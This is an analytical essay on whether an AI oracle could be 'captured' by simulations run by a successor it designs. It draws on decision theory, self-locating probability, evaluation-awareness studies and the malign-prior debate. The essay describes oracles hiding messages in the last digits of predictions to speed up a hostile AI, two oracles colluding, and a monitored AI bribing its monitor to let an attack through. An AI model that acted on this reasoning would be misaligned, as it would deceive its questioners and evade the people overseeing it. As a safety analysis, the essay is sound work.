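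The oracle's reason for including the goal is less clear. An oracle that knew it was real would gain nothing by including it, and would lose 0.05 by giving the favourable design. It has a motive only if it already thinks it may be in a simulation run by a successor with this goal. Two outcomes are then consistent. If the oracle gives the favourable design, the simulations that could justify its choice will exist. If it gives the honest design, they won't, and it was right to ignore them. The successor's goal makes the first outcome possible but doesn't explain why the oracle would expect it.

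The other reason to follow through applies only to a successor that is a policy-level reasoner. Such a successor counts the version of itself that the oracle considered while choosing a design as one of its own instances. If the oracle is more likely to choose a successor that would run the simulations, a policy of running them makes the successor more likely to exist. It therefore follows that policy even after it exists and could save computing power by not running them.

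Counterfactual mugging, a standard problem, illustrates this reasoning. In Casper's version, an honest and extremely good predictor tells you that it tossed a coin, which landed tails, and asks you for $1. If the coin had landed heads, the predictor would have given you $10, but only if you were the kind of agent that pays after tails. You know that the coin landed tails, so paying only loses you a dollar, and an agent following CDT refuses. But before the toss, a policy of paying is worth ½ × $10 − ½ × $1 = $4.50 and a policy of refusing is worth nothing, so a policy-level reasoner pays.

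The successor is in a slightly easier position, because it already has what the simulations were meant to secure. Its situation is closer to Parfit's hitchhiker, in which a driver finds you stranded in the desert and will take you to town only if he predicts that you will pay him once you are there. He is good at such predictions, and he takes you. In town, you are safe whether you pay or not. Casper treats this as equivalent to Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, where CDT and EDT both recommend taking the extra money. By the same reasoning, a causal or evidential successor would not use its computing power to run the simulations unless it wanted them for their own sake.

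The amount a policy-level successor should be willing to give up to run the simulations depends on how much following through raises its chance of existing. Suppose the oracle gives the successor's design with probability *a* if the successor would follow through and *b* if it would not. If existing is worth *V* to the successor and running the simulations uses up *C* of that value, following through has an expected value of *a* × (*V* − *C*) and refusing has an expected value of *b* × *V*. The successor should follow through when *C*/*V* is less than 1 − *b*/*a*. If following through raises its chance of existing from 1% to 2%, it should be willing to give up as much as half of *V*. If the chance rises only to 1.01%, it should still be willing to give up almost 1% of *V*.

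A successor that has taken control of a planet's resources might need far less than that for a thousand re-runs. Setting the reward takes almost no computation, so nearly all of it would go into simulating a laboratory that the oracle can't distinguish from the real one. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* notes that AIs with goals of this type often take few resources to satisfy, so other misaligned AIs or humans might easily win them over. It adds that such AIs might even respond to "remote incentives", which someone could offer without breaking into the AI project.

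The successor would use the least compute by making the oracle expect the simulations and then not running them. This works only if the oracle can't predict the betrayal, just as the hitchhiker can get a ride without paying only by fooling the driver. A policy-level successor that thinks the oracle can predict it well has a good reason to run the simulations. If it thinks the oracle can't predict it, it loses that reason, because its rule would then have no effect on whether it exists.

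### What the oracle has to foresee

In most scenarios of anthropic capture, the target has to guess what its simulators are like. Dr. Evil relies on the reputation of the Philosophy Defense Force, and an AI that worries about distant superintelligences has very little evidence about them. An oracle that designs its own possible simulator knows much more, because it can specify the successor's goals and decision procedure and examine both before it answers.

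But the oracle may find it hard to predict whether the successor will run the simulations, because the successor is more capable and might not run them until many years later. The oracle might predict that a strong chess program will try to win without being able to predict its moves. Similarly, it might know what the successor wants but not foresee an argument that persuades the successor to use its computing power in another way. People might also shut the successor down, or a rival might defeat it. Each of these possibilities makes the simulations less likely.

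The oracle also needs to know which answer the simulator will reward. *A testable framework for AI alignment* (2026) discusses this problem while proposing that AIs should believe they live in a simulation. It cites Robin Hanson's argument that people who suspect they are simulated have reason to focus on the present, make themselves amusing to watch and worry less about other people. Because believing in a simulation does not by itself lead to good behaviour, the framework specifies a purpose for the simulation, the development of humanity, so that an AI would expect to be rewarded for protecting people.

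A successor's design would also give its simulations a purpose, but many favourable designs are possible. Suppose there are 20, and each would produce a successor that rewards only its own design. If the oracle gives the seventh design, that successor will exist and reward exact copies of the oracle for giving it. The same is true of the other 19. The rewards would therefore support whichever design the oracle chose, but they don't determine which one it should choose.

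If the oracle doesn't know which successor would be simulating it, it may have to guess. Suppose it thinks there is a 50% chance that it is in a simulation, and that all 20 successors are equally likely to be running it. The honest design is worth 0.5 × 0.90 = 0.45. Any one of the favourable designs is worth 0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 1/20, which is also 0.45. Having 20 possible successors is therefore enough to cancel the advantage of any one of them, even though the threshold with a single successor was below 5%.

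The successors could reduce this problem by rewarding a family of similar designs. One design might also stand out, perhaps because the panel would give it the highest mark or because its successor would run by far the most simulations. Some simulators might reward honesty instead. For example, the owners of an honest successor could ask it to re-run the episode and reward the honest design. The oracle has to compare all of these possibilities, so the prospect of one hostile simulator does not determine its choice.

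### Future AIs that reward oracles

Armstrong has described two scenarios in which a future AI influences an oracle without simulating it. Both involve counterfactual oracles, which earn a reward only in an erasure, when people never see the answer.

In the first, an oracle predicts the value of some quantity two days from now. One day from now, other people will release a hostile AI that takes control of the world, including that quantity. Even if the oracle's answer was erased before any person read it, the AI can find it. The AI can then make the prediction come true, or it can seize the reward system and give the oracle the maximum reward.

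In return, it wants the answer to contain a message that would have led people to build a hostile AI sooner if they had read it. The oracle can hide the message in the last few digits of its prediction, where it barely reduces accuracy. Because the oracle doesn't know in advance whether there will be an erasure, it includes the message every time. Usually there is no erasure, so people read the message and build the hostile AI early.

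An AI in a history where nobody read the message rewards the oracle for it, to help a hostile AI in a history where somebody did. Dai pointed out that the AI giving the reward must therefore reason like the agent who pays in counterfactual mugging. The oracle needs only causal reasoning, because that AI controls the oracle's reward.

Several oracles can extend this into a chain. Suppose another oracle answers a day before the first one and also predicts two days ahead. The first oracle's message might bring a hostile AI into this earlier window. That AI could reward the earlier oracle for a message that brings the takeover forward again, and so on backward through any oracles whose prediction periods overlap. But the chain can only hasten the arrival of a hostile AI that would have existed anyway, because such an AI has to give the first reward.

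The second scenario removes this limit. Two counterfactual oracles run at the same time, with independent erasures. Each includes in its answer a design for an AI that will give the other oracle the maximum reward if the other has done the same. An oracle gives up very little reward by doing this, because it receives none when people read its answer.

Suppose each oracle's answer has a 1% chance of being erased. When the first oracle's answer is erased, there is a 99% chance that people can still read the second oracle's answer. If they build the AI that answer describes in time, the AI gives the first oracle the maximum reward. In the other 1% of cases, both answers are erased and the first oracle loses a little accuracy. People see at least one of the two designs 99.99% of the time.

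These two oracles could create a hostile AI that would otherwise never have existed. Armstrong does not consider this true acausal trade, since the AI will probably be able to see what the oracles did before it rewards them. His earlier method for preventing acausal trade therefore does not work here.

An oracle might also pass on a dangerous design without expecting anything in return. Hubinger and colleagues warn that a system built to predict people's work may instead predict the output of another AI, possibly without its users realising. For example, an oracle asked what design a research team would produce might predict that the team would rely on a hostile AI. The accurate answer would then be that AI's design, so the oracle could give a dangerous answer without any agent influencing it.

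### What simulation adds

In both of Armstrong's scenarios, the AI has to gain control before the oracle's reward is final, which is hard if people settle the reward quickly. If a panel marks a design on the afternoon it receives it, nobody has time to build the successor and let it take over before the episode ends. Simulation removes this deadline, because a successor that appears ten years later could still run episodes in which simulated panel members give their marks the same afternoon they receive the design.

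Other ways for a later AI to reward an earlier one depend on a failure of the episode limit. Carlsmith mentions an AI that wants the number recording its reward in a database never to change. This AI still cares about the future after its episode ends, so a successor could influence it by promising to protect the number. Redwood Research gives the example of an AI that monitors another AI for bad behaviour. The monitored AI might promise that if the monitor lets an attack through, it will reward that instance of the monitor after taking over. An episode-limited oracle would ignore both promises if the reward came after its episode, but a simulated reward arrives during the episode.

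A single oracle can specify the agent that will later simulate and reward its copies, so the argument doesn't require a second oracle or a hostile AI that was already going to exist.

Armstrong's oracles know which episode they are in, and the future AI can give them a real reward, whereas a successor that uses simulations can't reward the real oracle. The real oracle gives up 0.05, and all 1,000 rewards go to its copies. If it had reliable proof that it was real, it would return to the honest design, but the same proof would give the oracles in Armstrong's scenarios no reason to change their answers.

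## Whether the successor could reproduce the episode

Step 5 of the argument is that the oracle cannot tell from anything it observes whether it is in the real episode or a re-run. For that to be true, the successor's re-run has to match everything the oracle can observe in the real episode before it answers.

### What a faithful re-run requires

Suppose the oracle is a neural network that reads a text and writes a reply. A simulator needs four things to re-run its episode.

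- The oracle's code and weights. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they hold whatever the network has learned.
- The exact input, including the question, any standing instructions and any documents that came with it.
- The random seeds. Many AI systems make some of their choices with a random number generator, and the seed is the number that starts it. The same seed gives the same choices.
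- A reward channel that looks the same from inside. If the oracle values a number at a certain place in memory, the simulator has to write its reward in the corresponding place.

Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, suggest treating a language model as a program whose output depends on its architecture, weights, initial prompt and sampling settings.

An AI is much easier to copy than a person. To duplicate Dr. Evil, the Philosophy Defense Force had to reproduce his brain and build a replica of his battlestation. An AI's weights are a file, and developers copy such files whenever they run a model on several machines. The copy includes everything the oracle learned in training, so the simulator doesn't need to find out what the oracle remembers. The input is also a file, and even a request of 100,000 words takes up less than a megabyte.

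The simulator may not need to simulate a laboratory either. The oracle answers before it receives its reward, so if the oracle sees only the text, a short program can read the answer afterwards and write a 1 or a 0 as the reward. Each re-run then takes little more compute than running the oracle once. A simulated laboratory, which would take a lot of compute, is necessary only if the oracle can look around or talk to the panel while it works.

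### Whether an AI could tell in principle

Kovarik and colleagues study AI agents that watch simulations of their own interaction before they act. They argue that these simulations can be good enough because we understand how an AI runs on a computer, and nothing important about this changes if it runs inside a simulation on the same computer. The AI perceives its surroundings only through a stream of bits, and a simulator can in principle make that stream identical to the one the real world would supply.

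An AI can therefore have a fairly complete picture of the world, including the fact that such simulations occur, and still not know whether it is in one. Kovarik and colleagues contrast this with the human case. If we learned that we were in a simulation, our whole view of the world would change, and we would want to know who was running it and what their world was like. The AI would learn only which of several known places it was in.

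Another objection is that simulated consciousness is not real, so a conscious AI could tell that it was not simulated. Kovarik and colleagues reply that this would protect only advanced AIs, since developers already test many simpler agents that can't tell a test from real use. That reply doesn't help much here, because an oracle that can design a successor is an advanced AI. But the point about the stream of bits still applies. A real oracle and its simulated copy both run on ordinary computers, so it is hard to see why only one would be conscious.

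A single visible difference can be enough for an agent to tell whether it is in a simulation. In the simplest game that Kovarik and colleagues consider, two agents watch one simulation of themselves on a screen and then act. The simulated agents have no screen, so any agent that sees one knows it is real, and the simulation no longer affects what it does. The remedy is to let the simulated agents watch simulations too, with a small chance each time (1%, for example) that the device does not run one, so that the chain eventually ends.

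Kovarik and colleagues take practical difficulties more seriously. In one of their examples, Alice and Bob each write a program that determines how much to donate to a charity, and a trusted third party runs both. The programs receive only a list of numbers and return one number. Kovarik and colleagues are confident that neither program could distinguish a simulated run from the real one, provided the software has no flaws. But if the programs had to log in to their owners' bank accounts to make the payment, the third party would have to build a convincing copy of the bank.

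They find it plausible that reproducing the episode becomes much harder as the oracle interacts more with the world. An oracle that reads one request and writes one design is similar to the donation program. But designing a powerful AI might take weeks of experiments, web searches and questions to the staff, which would make the oracle more like the program with access to the bank. The successor's task is easy only if the questioners can get a useful design from an oracle that has very little contact with the world.

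### Exact copies and copies that only seem the same

If the re-run uses the same code, input and seeds, the simulated oracle is an exact copy, and no amount of intelligence will let it tell whether it is the original. Suppose the oracle looks for awkward phrasing in the request as a sign of a simulation. It runs the same computation on the same words in the original run and the re-run, so it reaches the same conclusion in both. If the original correctly decides that it is real, its simulated copies wrongly decide the same.

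Slight differences in how processors round numbers can keep a re-run from being exact, since one changed word early in an answer can alter everything after it. But the successor only needs a copy that is indistinguishable to the oracle, meaning that nothing the oracle has access to reveals whether it is in the original or the re-run. A re-run with a new seed might produce a different design, but the oracle can't tell from the seed which one it is in, because it has no record of the original to compare.

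Even a visible difference helps the oracle work out whether it is simulated only if it has some way to know which version belongs to the real world. If the successor has lost the date of the request and guesses wrongly, the simulated oracle might see 4 May where the real one saw 9 May. Neither oracle knows which date is the original, so neither can tell from the date whether it is simulated.

### The problem of missing information

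The successor has an advantage over most simulators in the literature on anthropic capture, because it may inherit the laboratory's records. If the laboratory kept the oracle's weights and a log of the request, the successor can load the weights and replay the request. (Deleting these records is one possible precaution.) The log should also contain the design the oracle gave, so the successor can check its re-run against it. A re-run that reproduces the design word for word is almost certainly faithful.

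A distant superintelligence has no such log, so it has to work out which oracles exist elsewhere and what people ask them. In the discussion of *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, critics raised this as an objection to Matolcsi's proposal, in which a successful civilisation simulates AIs like the ones that took over in less fortunate histories. If the simulators lack *N* bits of information about the AI they want to influence, about 2^*N* candidates fit what they know. That is about a million candidates for 20 missing bits and about 10³⁰ for 100. The resources needed to cover every candidate grow exponentially with *N*, and if the simulators cover only a few, an AI in the real world can be confident that it isn't in one of their simulations.

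One critic compared this to gas that was once squeezed into a corner of a chamber and has long since spread out. A plausible arrangement of the particles now is easy to write down, but finding one that would return to the corner if time ran backwards is extremely hard. Similarly, simulators can easily invent a plausible civilisation, but it probably won't be one that physics actually produced.

Matolcsi replied that the simulated AI doesn't have to match the real one. He imagined an AI that wants paperclips and another that wants corkscrews, living in very different worlds. Both know that one of them is simulated, but neither knows which. He expects both to accept the offer of ten planets for sparing one. He also argued that a young AI is no better than the simulators at judging which details real history would produce. It may know its creator's name and the strength of gravity, but these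 facts are equally surprising to it whether it is real or simulated, so they aren't evidence against a simulation.

The critics still objected that an AI should prefer simple explanations of what it sees, and that "I am in this particular simulation" takes more information to specify than "I am in the real world", because the simulators could have run many other simulations. Matolcsi answered that specifying a server on a distant planet takes no more information than specifying the real Earth.

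The objection is much weaker if the successor has full records. These would specify which laboratory, oracle and request to simulate, so *N* would be close to zero. A few gaps would be easy to fill. If the log lacked only the day of the year, the successor could run all 365 versions. But if the oracle's weights were lost, the successor would have to train a new oracle, because a large network has billions of weights, far too many to guess. The new oracle might not be similar enough to the original.

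But the successor inherits the records only if people build it. If the oracle gives the honest design, a different successor gets them. A hostile successor that exists only in some other history has no more access to the records than a distant superintelligence does, so the missing-information objection fully applies to it.

### How well current models recognise tests

Research on "evaluation awareness", a language model's ability to tell a test from real use, gives some idea of how well an AI can detect an artificial situation.

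In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 records of conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They asked each model up to five closed questions about every record, such as whether a subtly wrong answer would have harmed anyone, and measured how often the model rated a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect detection 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three closed-source developers outscored its predecessors. Li and colleagues treat such scores as an upper limit on what models notice unprompted, as long as the models answer honestly.

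The models' internal activity also shows signs of this awareness. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), simple classifiers that read this activity separated test prompts from real ones in all six models studied, scoring above 0.7 on the same scale. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations appear to largely distinguish tests from real usage, with only modest effects on behaviour so far.

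Anthropic has also measured how often such awareness influences what a model does. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 (the model's safety report) reports that the model's internal state linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema complains that the card has little information about how the awareness changed the model's behaviour.

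Whether a model detects a test depends heavily on how artificial the test is. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-5.2 classify its own transcripts. The model labelled as evaluations at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each type of conventional test, but only 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations. In its reasoning, it cited obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py.

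The team also took real conversations, removed the model's last reply and had the model write a new one. On these replays, all three measures of evaluation awareness stayed within 2.6 times their rates in real use.

Replaying work that involves tools is harder, because something has to stand in for the files and services the model uses. Williams and colleagues tried this with coding sessions by OpenAI employees, using GPT-5.4 to simulate the tools' responses. They then showed another instance of GPT-5.4 a real ending and a simulated one and asked it to pick the real one. At first, it picked the simulated ending only 11.6% of the time. The team then gave the simulator the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. The rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

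Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that OpenAI still warns that inconsistent tool responses can reveal that a conversation is a replay of a real one, and that each generation of models notices such flaws more easily. The article also describes a study of six models by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen. In 57.0% to 83.7% of runs of one safety test, the models mentioned in their reasoning that they were being tested, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of roughly comparable cases from real use.

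### Why these results may not carry over to a re-run

Most of these tests differ from real use in ways that a re-run would not. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) separates two sources of suspicion, the task and the environment, by taking tasks from real coding sessions and running them inside test software. A successor's re-run uses the real task, so only the environment could reveal that it is a re-run. If the oracle's whole environment is a text that the successor has a copy of, the oracle could not tell the re-run from the original. A model that scores 0.89 at spotting human-made tests would score 0.5, which is chance, on exact re-runs.

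The balance of ability would also differ. Today, people with limited time write tests for models that have read a great deal about testing. The successor would be more capable than the oracle it was trying to fool. In the OpenAI experiment, the simulator was the same model as the judge, and with good records it nearly matched the judge. But that experiment covered only the end of each session, and the original session helps the simulator less when the model takes a very different path. An oracle that spent weeks using tools would have many more chances to catch a mistake.

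A model can also suspect a test without detecting any sign of one. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), models whose instructions described a real deployment still gave a 15% to 55% probability that they were being evaluated. An oracle could have the same suspicion in the real episode, but this wouldn't necessarily help the successor, because an oracle that thinks its own developers are testing it should expect them to reward the honest design.

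## How probable it is that the oracle is simulated

If the oracle can't tell from its observations whether it is in the real episode or a re-run, it has to estimate how many episodes like this one exist and what share of them are simulated. Step 6 of the argument is that this estimate leaves a non-negligible chance that the oracle is in a simulation. The size of that chance depends on how the oracle counts its possible instances and on what it believes about itself.

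### Counting the instances

Suppose the oracle is certain that a simulator runs *N* simulated episodes in addition to the one real episode. If it gives equal weight to all *N* + 1 indistinguishable instances of itself, its probability of being simulated is *N*/(*N* + 1), which is about 99.9% when *N* is 1,000.

An oracle would rarely be certain that the simulator exists. Let *s* be the probability it gives to this before it considers its own position. With probability *s*, the world contains one real instance and *N* simulated ones. With probability 1 − *s*, it contains only the real one.

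Under SSA, with a reference class that contains only the instances of this episode, every member of the class observes the same thing whether or not the simulator exists. The observation therefore leaves the probability that the simulator exists at *s*. If it exists, a fraction *N*/(*N* + 1) of the instances are simulated, so the oracle's probability of being simulated is *sN*/(*N* + 1).

Under SIA, the oracle multiplies the probability of each world by the number of instances in it. This gives *s*(*N* + 1) for the world with the simulator and 1 − *s* for the world without it, for a total of 1 + *sN*. The simulated instances account for *sN* of that total, so the probability of being simulated is *sN*/(1 + *sN*).

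With *s* = 0.01 and *N* = 1,000, the probability that the oracle is simulated is just under 1% under SSA and 10/11, or about 91%, under SIA. In the earlier example, the oracle needed a probability above 4.8% to prefer the favourable design, so the choice between SSA and SIA alone could determine which design it gives.

The rules also differ on whether running more simulations helps the simulator. Under SSA with this narrow reference class, the probability cannot exceed *s*, however large *N* is. Under SIA, the probability can be high even when *s* is tiny, if *N* is large enough. If *s* is one in a billion and *N* is a trillion, *sN* is 1,000 and the oracle is 99.9% sure it is simulated. Critics of SIA object to results like this, in which a far-fetched hypothesis becomes almost certain because it involves enough copies.

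The SIA formula has the same form as the simulated share in Bostrom's simulation argument, *fN*/(*fN* + 1), but Bostrom's *f* is the fraction of civilisations that run simulations rather than a probability. If there were many laboratories like this one, and simulators re-ran the episodes of 1% of them 1,000 times each, simulated instances would outnumber real ones by ten to one and SSA would also give 10/11. The two rules disagree here because there is only one laboratory and the oracle doesn't know what happens after its episode.

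### A wider reference class

The reference class might also include observers in other situations, such as people or other AI systems. Suppose there are *M* of these, whether or not the simulator exists. If the simulator exists, *N* + 1 of the *M* + *N* + 1 observers are in this episode, compared with 1 of *M* + 1 if it doesn't. A randomly chosen observer is therefore more likely to be in this episode if the simulator exists, so being in the episode is evidence for the simulator.

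Let *r* = (*M* + 1)/(*M* + *N* + 1). The SSA probability of being simulated becomes *sNr*/(*s*(*N* + 1)*r* + 1 − *s*). When *M* is zero, this reduces to *sN*/(*N* + 1). As *M* grows, *r* approaches 1 and the result approaches the SIA value. For *s* = 0.01 and *N* = 1,000:

| Other observers in the reference class | Probability of being simulated |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 10 | 9.9% |
| 100 | 48% |
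| 1,000 | 83% |
| 1,000,000 | 91% |

This holds only if the other observers are equally numerous in both worlds. A successor that took control might fill the galaxy with new minds. If there are ten billion other observers without the successor and a million billion more with it, *r* is about 1/100,000 and the probability falls to about 0.01%, because a random observer in such a crowded world would be very unlikely to be in this episode. SSA can therefore yield almost any probability between nearly zero and 91%, depending on which observers belong in the class.

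### The oracle's view of its own disposition

In the calculations so far, *s* describes something outside the oracle's control. But suppose the only possible simulator is the successor that this oracle designs, and that it exists and runs the simulations if and only if the real instance gives the favourable design. Then *s* is the oracle's credence that the real instance gives the favourable design. Call this *q*. The probability of being simulated is *qN*/(*N* + 1) under narrow SSA and *qN*/(1 + *qN*) under SIA. (If the successor might never be built or might not follow through, *q* has to be multiplied by the chance that it does both.)

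To estimate the probability that it is simulated, the oracle therefore has to predict how an oracle like itself would answer. Dr. Evil didn't need to make such a prediction, because his duplicate already existed whatever he decided. If the oracle is sure that it would give the honest design, *q* is zero and it can conclude that it is real, no matter how it counts. If it is sure that it would give the favourable design, *q* is 1 and both rules give a probability of *N*/(*N* + 1) that it is simulated.

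Between these extremes, the oracle's initial opinion of itself may decide the outcome. With *N* = 1,000 and the 4.8% threshold, the oracle prefers the favourable design if *q* is above about 4.8% under narrow SSA, or above 1 in 20,000 under SIA. When it notices that oracles reasoning this way give the favourable design, *q* rises toward 1. If *q* starts lower, the oracle prefers the honest design, and the same reflection lowers *q* toward zero. The facts about the laboratory don't determine where *q* starts, but training might. An oracle that had read many stories about captured oracles might start with a higher *q* than one that had never met the idea.

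SIA has a stranger consequence if the copies are exact and so share the oracle's disposition. Suppose the oracle initially thinks there is a 1% chance that it is disposed to give the favourable design. An oracle with that disposition would have 1,001 instances, so this possibility gets a weight of 0.01 × 1,001 = 10.01. An honest oracle would have only one instance, so that possibility gets a weight of 0.99. The oracle would therefore become 91% confident that it is disposed to give the favourable design, only because that disposition comes with more instances. It could not just accept this as a forecast, because it still has to choose, and its choice would reveal which disposition it has.

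An oracle that chooses its words partly at random, as many language models do, may never reach a *q* of exactly zero. If it had a one-in-a-million chance of giving the favourable design, 1,000 simulations would be far too few to capture the oracle. The successor would need more than 50,000 under SIA, and no number would be enough under narrow SSA.

### Must the oracle weight its copies equally?

All these formulas give equal weight to instances in the same world, as Elga's indifference principle requires. The principle supports the fraction *N*/(*N* + 1) but does not help the oracle estimate *s* or *q*.

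Weatherson thinks that even the equal weights are unjustified, because assigning them confuses risk with uncertainty. A roulette player doesn't know where the ball will land but has good reason to give each of the 37 slots the same probability. Nobody has a comparable reason to assign an exact probability to a nuclear attack on an American city this century. Weatherson thinks the question of which duplicate one is is more like the nuclear attack. He would represent a person's opinion by a range of probabilities. If two positions are symmetrical, "I am the original" and "I am the copy" should have the same range, but that range could be 0.4 to 0.6 or even 0 to 1.

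He also rejects the step in Elga's argument that treats waking as no evidence about a coin toss with a 10% chance of heads. In Elga's case, only Al wakes if the coin lands heads, and only his duplicate wakes if it lands tails. Whoever wakes therefore knows that the coin landed heads if and only if he is Al, which links the coin toss, whose chances are known, to the question of who he is, which has no known chance.

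He compares this to a bet on a six-horse race. Mack rolls a fair die and backs the horse with that number. Jane knows how he chose but knows nothing about the horses. When she hears that Mack has won, she learns that the die landed on 2 if and only if horse 2 won. Her probability of 1/6 for that roll is no longer secure, because it now depends on horse 2's chance of winning, which she can't judge.

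The step also looks weak in Bayesian terms, which Azhar and colleagues use to analyze the Dr. Evil scenario. Let *a* be the probability the person gives to being Al before learning who was allowed to wake. The probability of heads is then 0.1*a*/(0.1*a* + 0.9(1 − *a*)). This equals 10% only if *a* is 1/2, so the step works only for someone who already considers the two positions equally likely.

Builes, in *Center Indifference and Skepticism*, defends equal weights against Weatherson. He asks why a range of credences should run from 0.317 to 0.753 rather than from 0.292 to 0.819. The range from 0 to 1 is less arbitrary, but it implies that you are no more confident that 2 + 2 = 4 than that you are in the first of two identical rooms. He also argues that unequal weights lead to a strange disagreement. Suppose one of two duplicates will be tortured and you think you are probably the safe one.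 Your twin has the same evidence and also thinks he is probably safe, so each of you expects the other to be tortured.

Even if Weatherson is right, a range of probabilities would not necessarily protect the questioners. If the oracle's probability of being simulated ranges from 0 to 1, then under the rewards in the earlier example, the expected value of the honest design ranges from 0 to 0.90, and that of the favourable design from 0.85 to 1. A cautious oracle that compares the worst cases would choose the favourable design.

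Weatherson also objects that Elga assumes people in indistinguishable situations have the same evidence. Externalists about evidence, such as the philosopher Timothy Williamson, disagree. They think a person with hands has evidence that she is not a brain in a vat, even though such a brain could have the same experiences. By analogy, a real oracle might have evidence that real people are questioning it. Builes accepts that his version of the principle, which applies only to positions compatible with one's evidence, would then give the oracle no reason to think it might be a copy.

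The probability an oracle assigns to being simulated depends partly on its design. Developers might build one that always treats a request as proof that real people sent it. It would be wrong in all 1,000 simulations, but the successor would have no influence over the real instance.

A further difficulty is that the successor runs its simulations after the real episode, whereas Dr. Evil and his duplicate exist at the same time. This matters if presentism is true, the view that only present things exist. Builes points out that a presentist might take a "possible world" to include only what exists at one time, or everything that ever exists. On the narrower reading, the principle does not require equal weights for a real episode and a re-run ten years later. He concludes that how to apply the principle depends on one's metaphysics.

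Adlam (2024) goes further than Weatherson. She argues in *Against Self-Location* that no way of assigning purely self-locating credences is ever rationally compelling. An example of such a credence is the probability of being one instance rather than another when you know everything else about the world. From a practical point of view, she thinks, these credences just encode a person's goals. If so, greater intelligence would not by itself lead an oracle to assign a probability of *N*/(*N* + 1) to being simulated. The probability it assigned would reflect the goals and habits of reasoning it acquired in training.

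### Whether experience would correct the oracle

Christiano hoped that an AI would learn from its wrong predictions that it was not in a simulation. In the comments on the Arbital page about distant superintelligences, he also calls it a "critical learning failure" for an AI to give equal weight to every observer in its situation. If the AI made only a few errors because of its beliefs about simulations, people could limit the damage by correcting each one. But he warns that many prediction systems could make the same mistake at once, before anyone intervened.

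Christiano compares this AI with AIXI, an idealised agent that weighs every computable hypothesis about its inputs and acts to maximise reward. AIXI has to predict about as well as any single predictor, including simple ones that reject the simulation argument. He thinks it is debatable whether AIXI would assign a probability of 50% or 99.999% to being in a simulation, but that people should agree it would not assign one with dozens of nines. Equal weighting has no such limit, because *N*/(*N* + 1) gets closer to 1 with every extra copy.

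The reply to Christiano pointed out that correction may still fail if the simulations are real. Suppose the oracle remembers 100 earlier questions after which nothing unusual happened. A successor that copies the oracle's weights and records can give every simulated instance the same memories. The real oracle and a copy are then equally likely to have these memories, so having them isn't evidence of being real. Christiano answered that calling the belief "true" or "false" here takes too much philosophy for granted.

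His view has a practical basis, because developers train the oracle only on real episodes. Training would discourage the oracle from acting on the simulation hypothesis if doing so lowered its reward in those episodes, but on most questions it wouldn't. An oracle that is 90% sure it is simulated and one that is sure it is real would give the same melting point for an alloy, unless a simulator had a reason to reward a different answer. Training could therefore leave both kinds of oracle intact, and they might first differ when asked to design a successor. People might not discover the difference until after they had built that successor.

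### The malign prior

A related debate concerns idealised predictors that don't count copies directly. The Solomonoff prior assigns probabilities before any data is seen, based on every program that could produce the data, with shorter programs given more weight. Each extra bit halves the weight, so a program ten bits shorter than another has 1,024 times its weight. To predict the next digit after 0101, you compare the total weight of the programs that print 01010 with that of the programs that print 01011.

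Christiano argued that this prior is "malign", meaning that agents with their own goals could control some of its predictions. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) explains the argument with an example in which someone uses the prior to predict what a person will type. One program might simulate our whole universe and read off the typing. Another might simulate a different universe whose inhabitants simulate ours and output the same typing. The second program could be shorter if the universe it simulates has simpler laws, and the prior ignores running time.

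The inhabitants of that universe could work out that their output affects predictions in ours. They would then have a reason to predict accurately until an important decision came up, and then output whatever served their goals. This plan doesn't make the program longer, because the inhabitants think of it themselves.

Xu roughly estimates that specifying a universe that produces such agents might take only 10 to 1,000 bytes, while specifying who is using the prior, and for which decision, would take about a megabyte. The agents can also concentrate on users whose version of the prior favours the agents' universe. Xu guesses that this multiplies their influence by between a million and a billion, and that attending only to important decisions multiplies it by another 1,000. Together, these have about the same effect as making the program 30 to 40 bits shorter.

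A reviewer of Xu's post objected that with enough data, Solomonoff's method predicts as well as the best program in any computable world, so agents that give wrong answers would lose their influence. The reviewer added that this guarantee can fail when the predictions affect the world, as an oracle's design for a successor would. Another commenter pointed out that the agents could wait to give wrong answers until an important decision on which the predictor gets no feedback.

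The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy argued in a separate review that the problem is not specific to Solomonoff's method. She imagines a being that wakes in a chalk circle, and seven wizards tell it they have summoned it to save their world. The being wonders why it is the summoned being rather than a wizard or a milkmaid. The laws of that world don't explain this, but the simulation hypothesis does, because simulators would have a reason to focus on the being whose decisions matter most.

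Kosoy thinks the same reasoning could affect any AI, including a neural network, that favours simple explanations, frames its hypotheses in terms of its own inputs and outputs, and can estimate what kinds of simulators exist. An oracle might similarly look for an explanation of why it happens to be the system that designs the first superintelligence. A commenter replied that it was hard to imagine being more than 95% confident in any argument of this kind. That doubt offers little reassurance, because a probability of 5% may be enough to change the oracle's answer.

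### A simpler version

In *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024), Matolcsi argues that the argument doesn't depend on the Solomonoff prior. In his example, people ask an oracle whether their president will approve, ten years later, of how they handled a conflict with aliens. The oracle predicts honestly and would normally expect war to turn out better. But it thinks it is probably in a simulation that needs little compute because it contains only the oracle and its inputs, and that the simulators probably share more values with the aliens than with humans. It expects the simulators to show it an approving president if it recommends giving in, so it predicts approval for that choice.

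The people in the example can reasonably disagree with the oracle about whether they are in a simulation. A simulator that wants to influence the oracle does not need to simulate a farmer's life in detail, so a farmer has less reason than the oracle to suspect being simulated. The same may be true of the panel, because if the successor's re-runs contain only the oracle and the text it receives, panel members with ordinary lives could be confident that they are real, even if the oracle could not.

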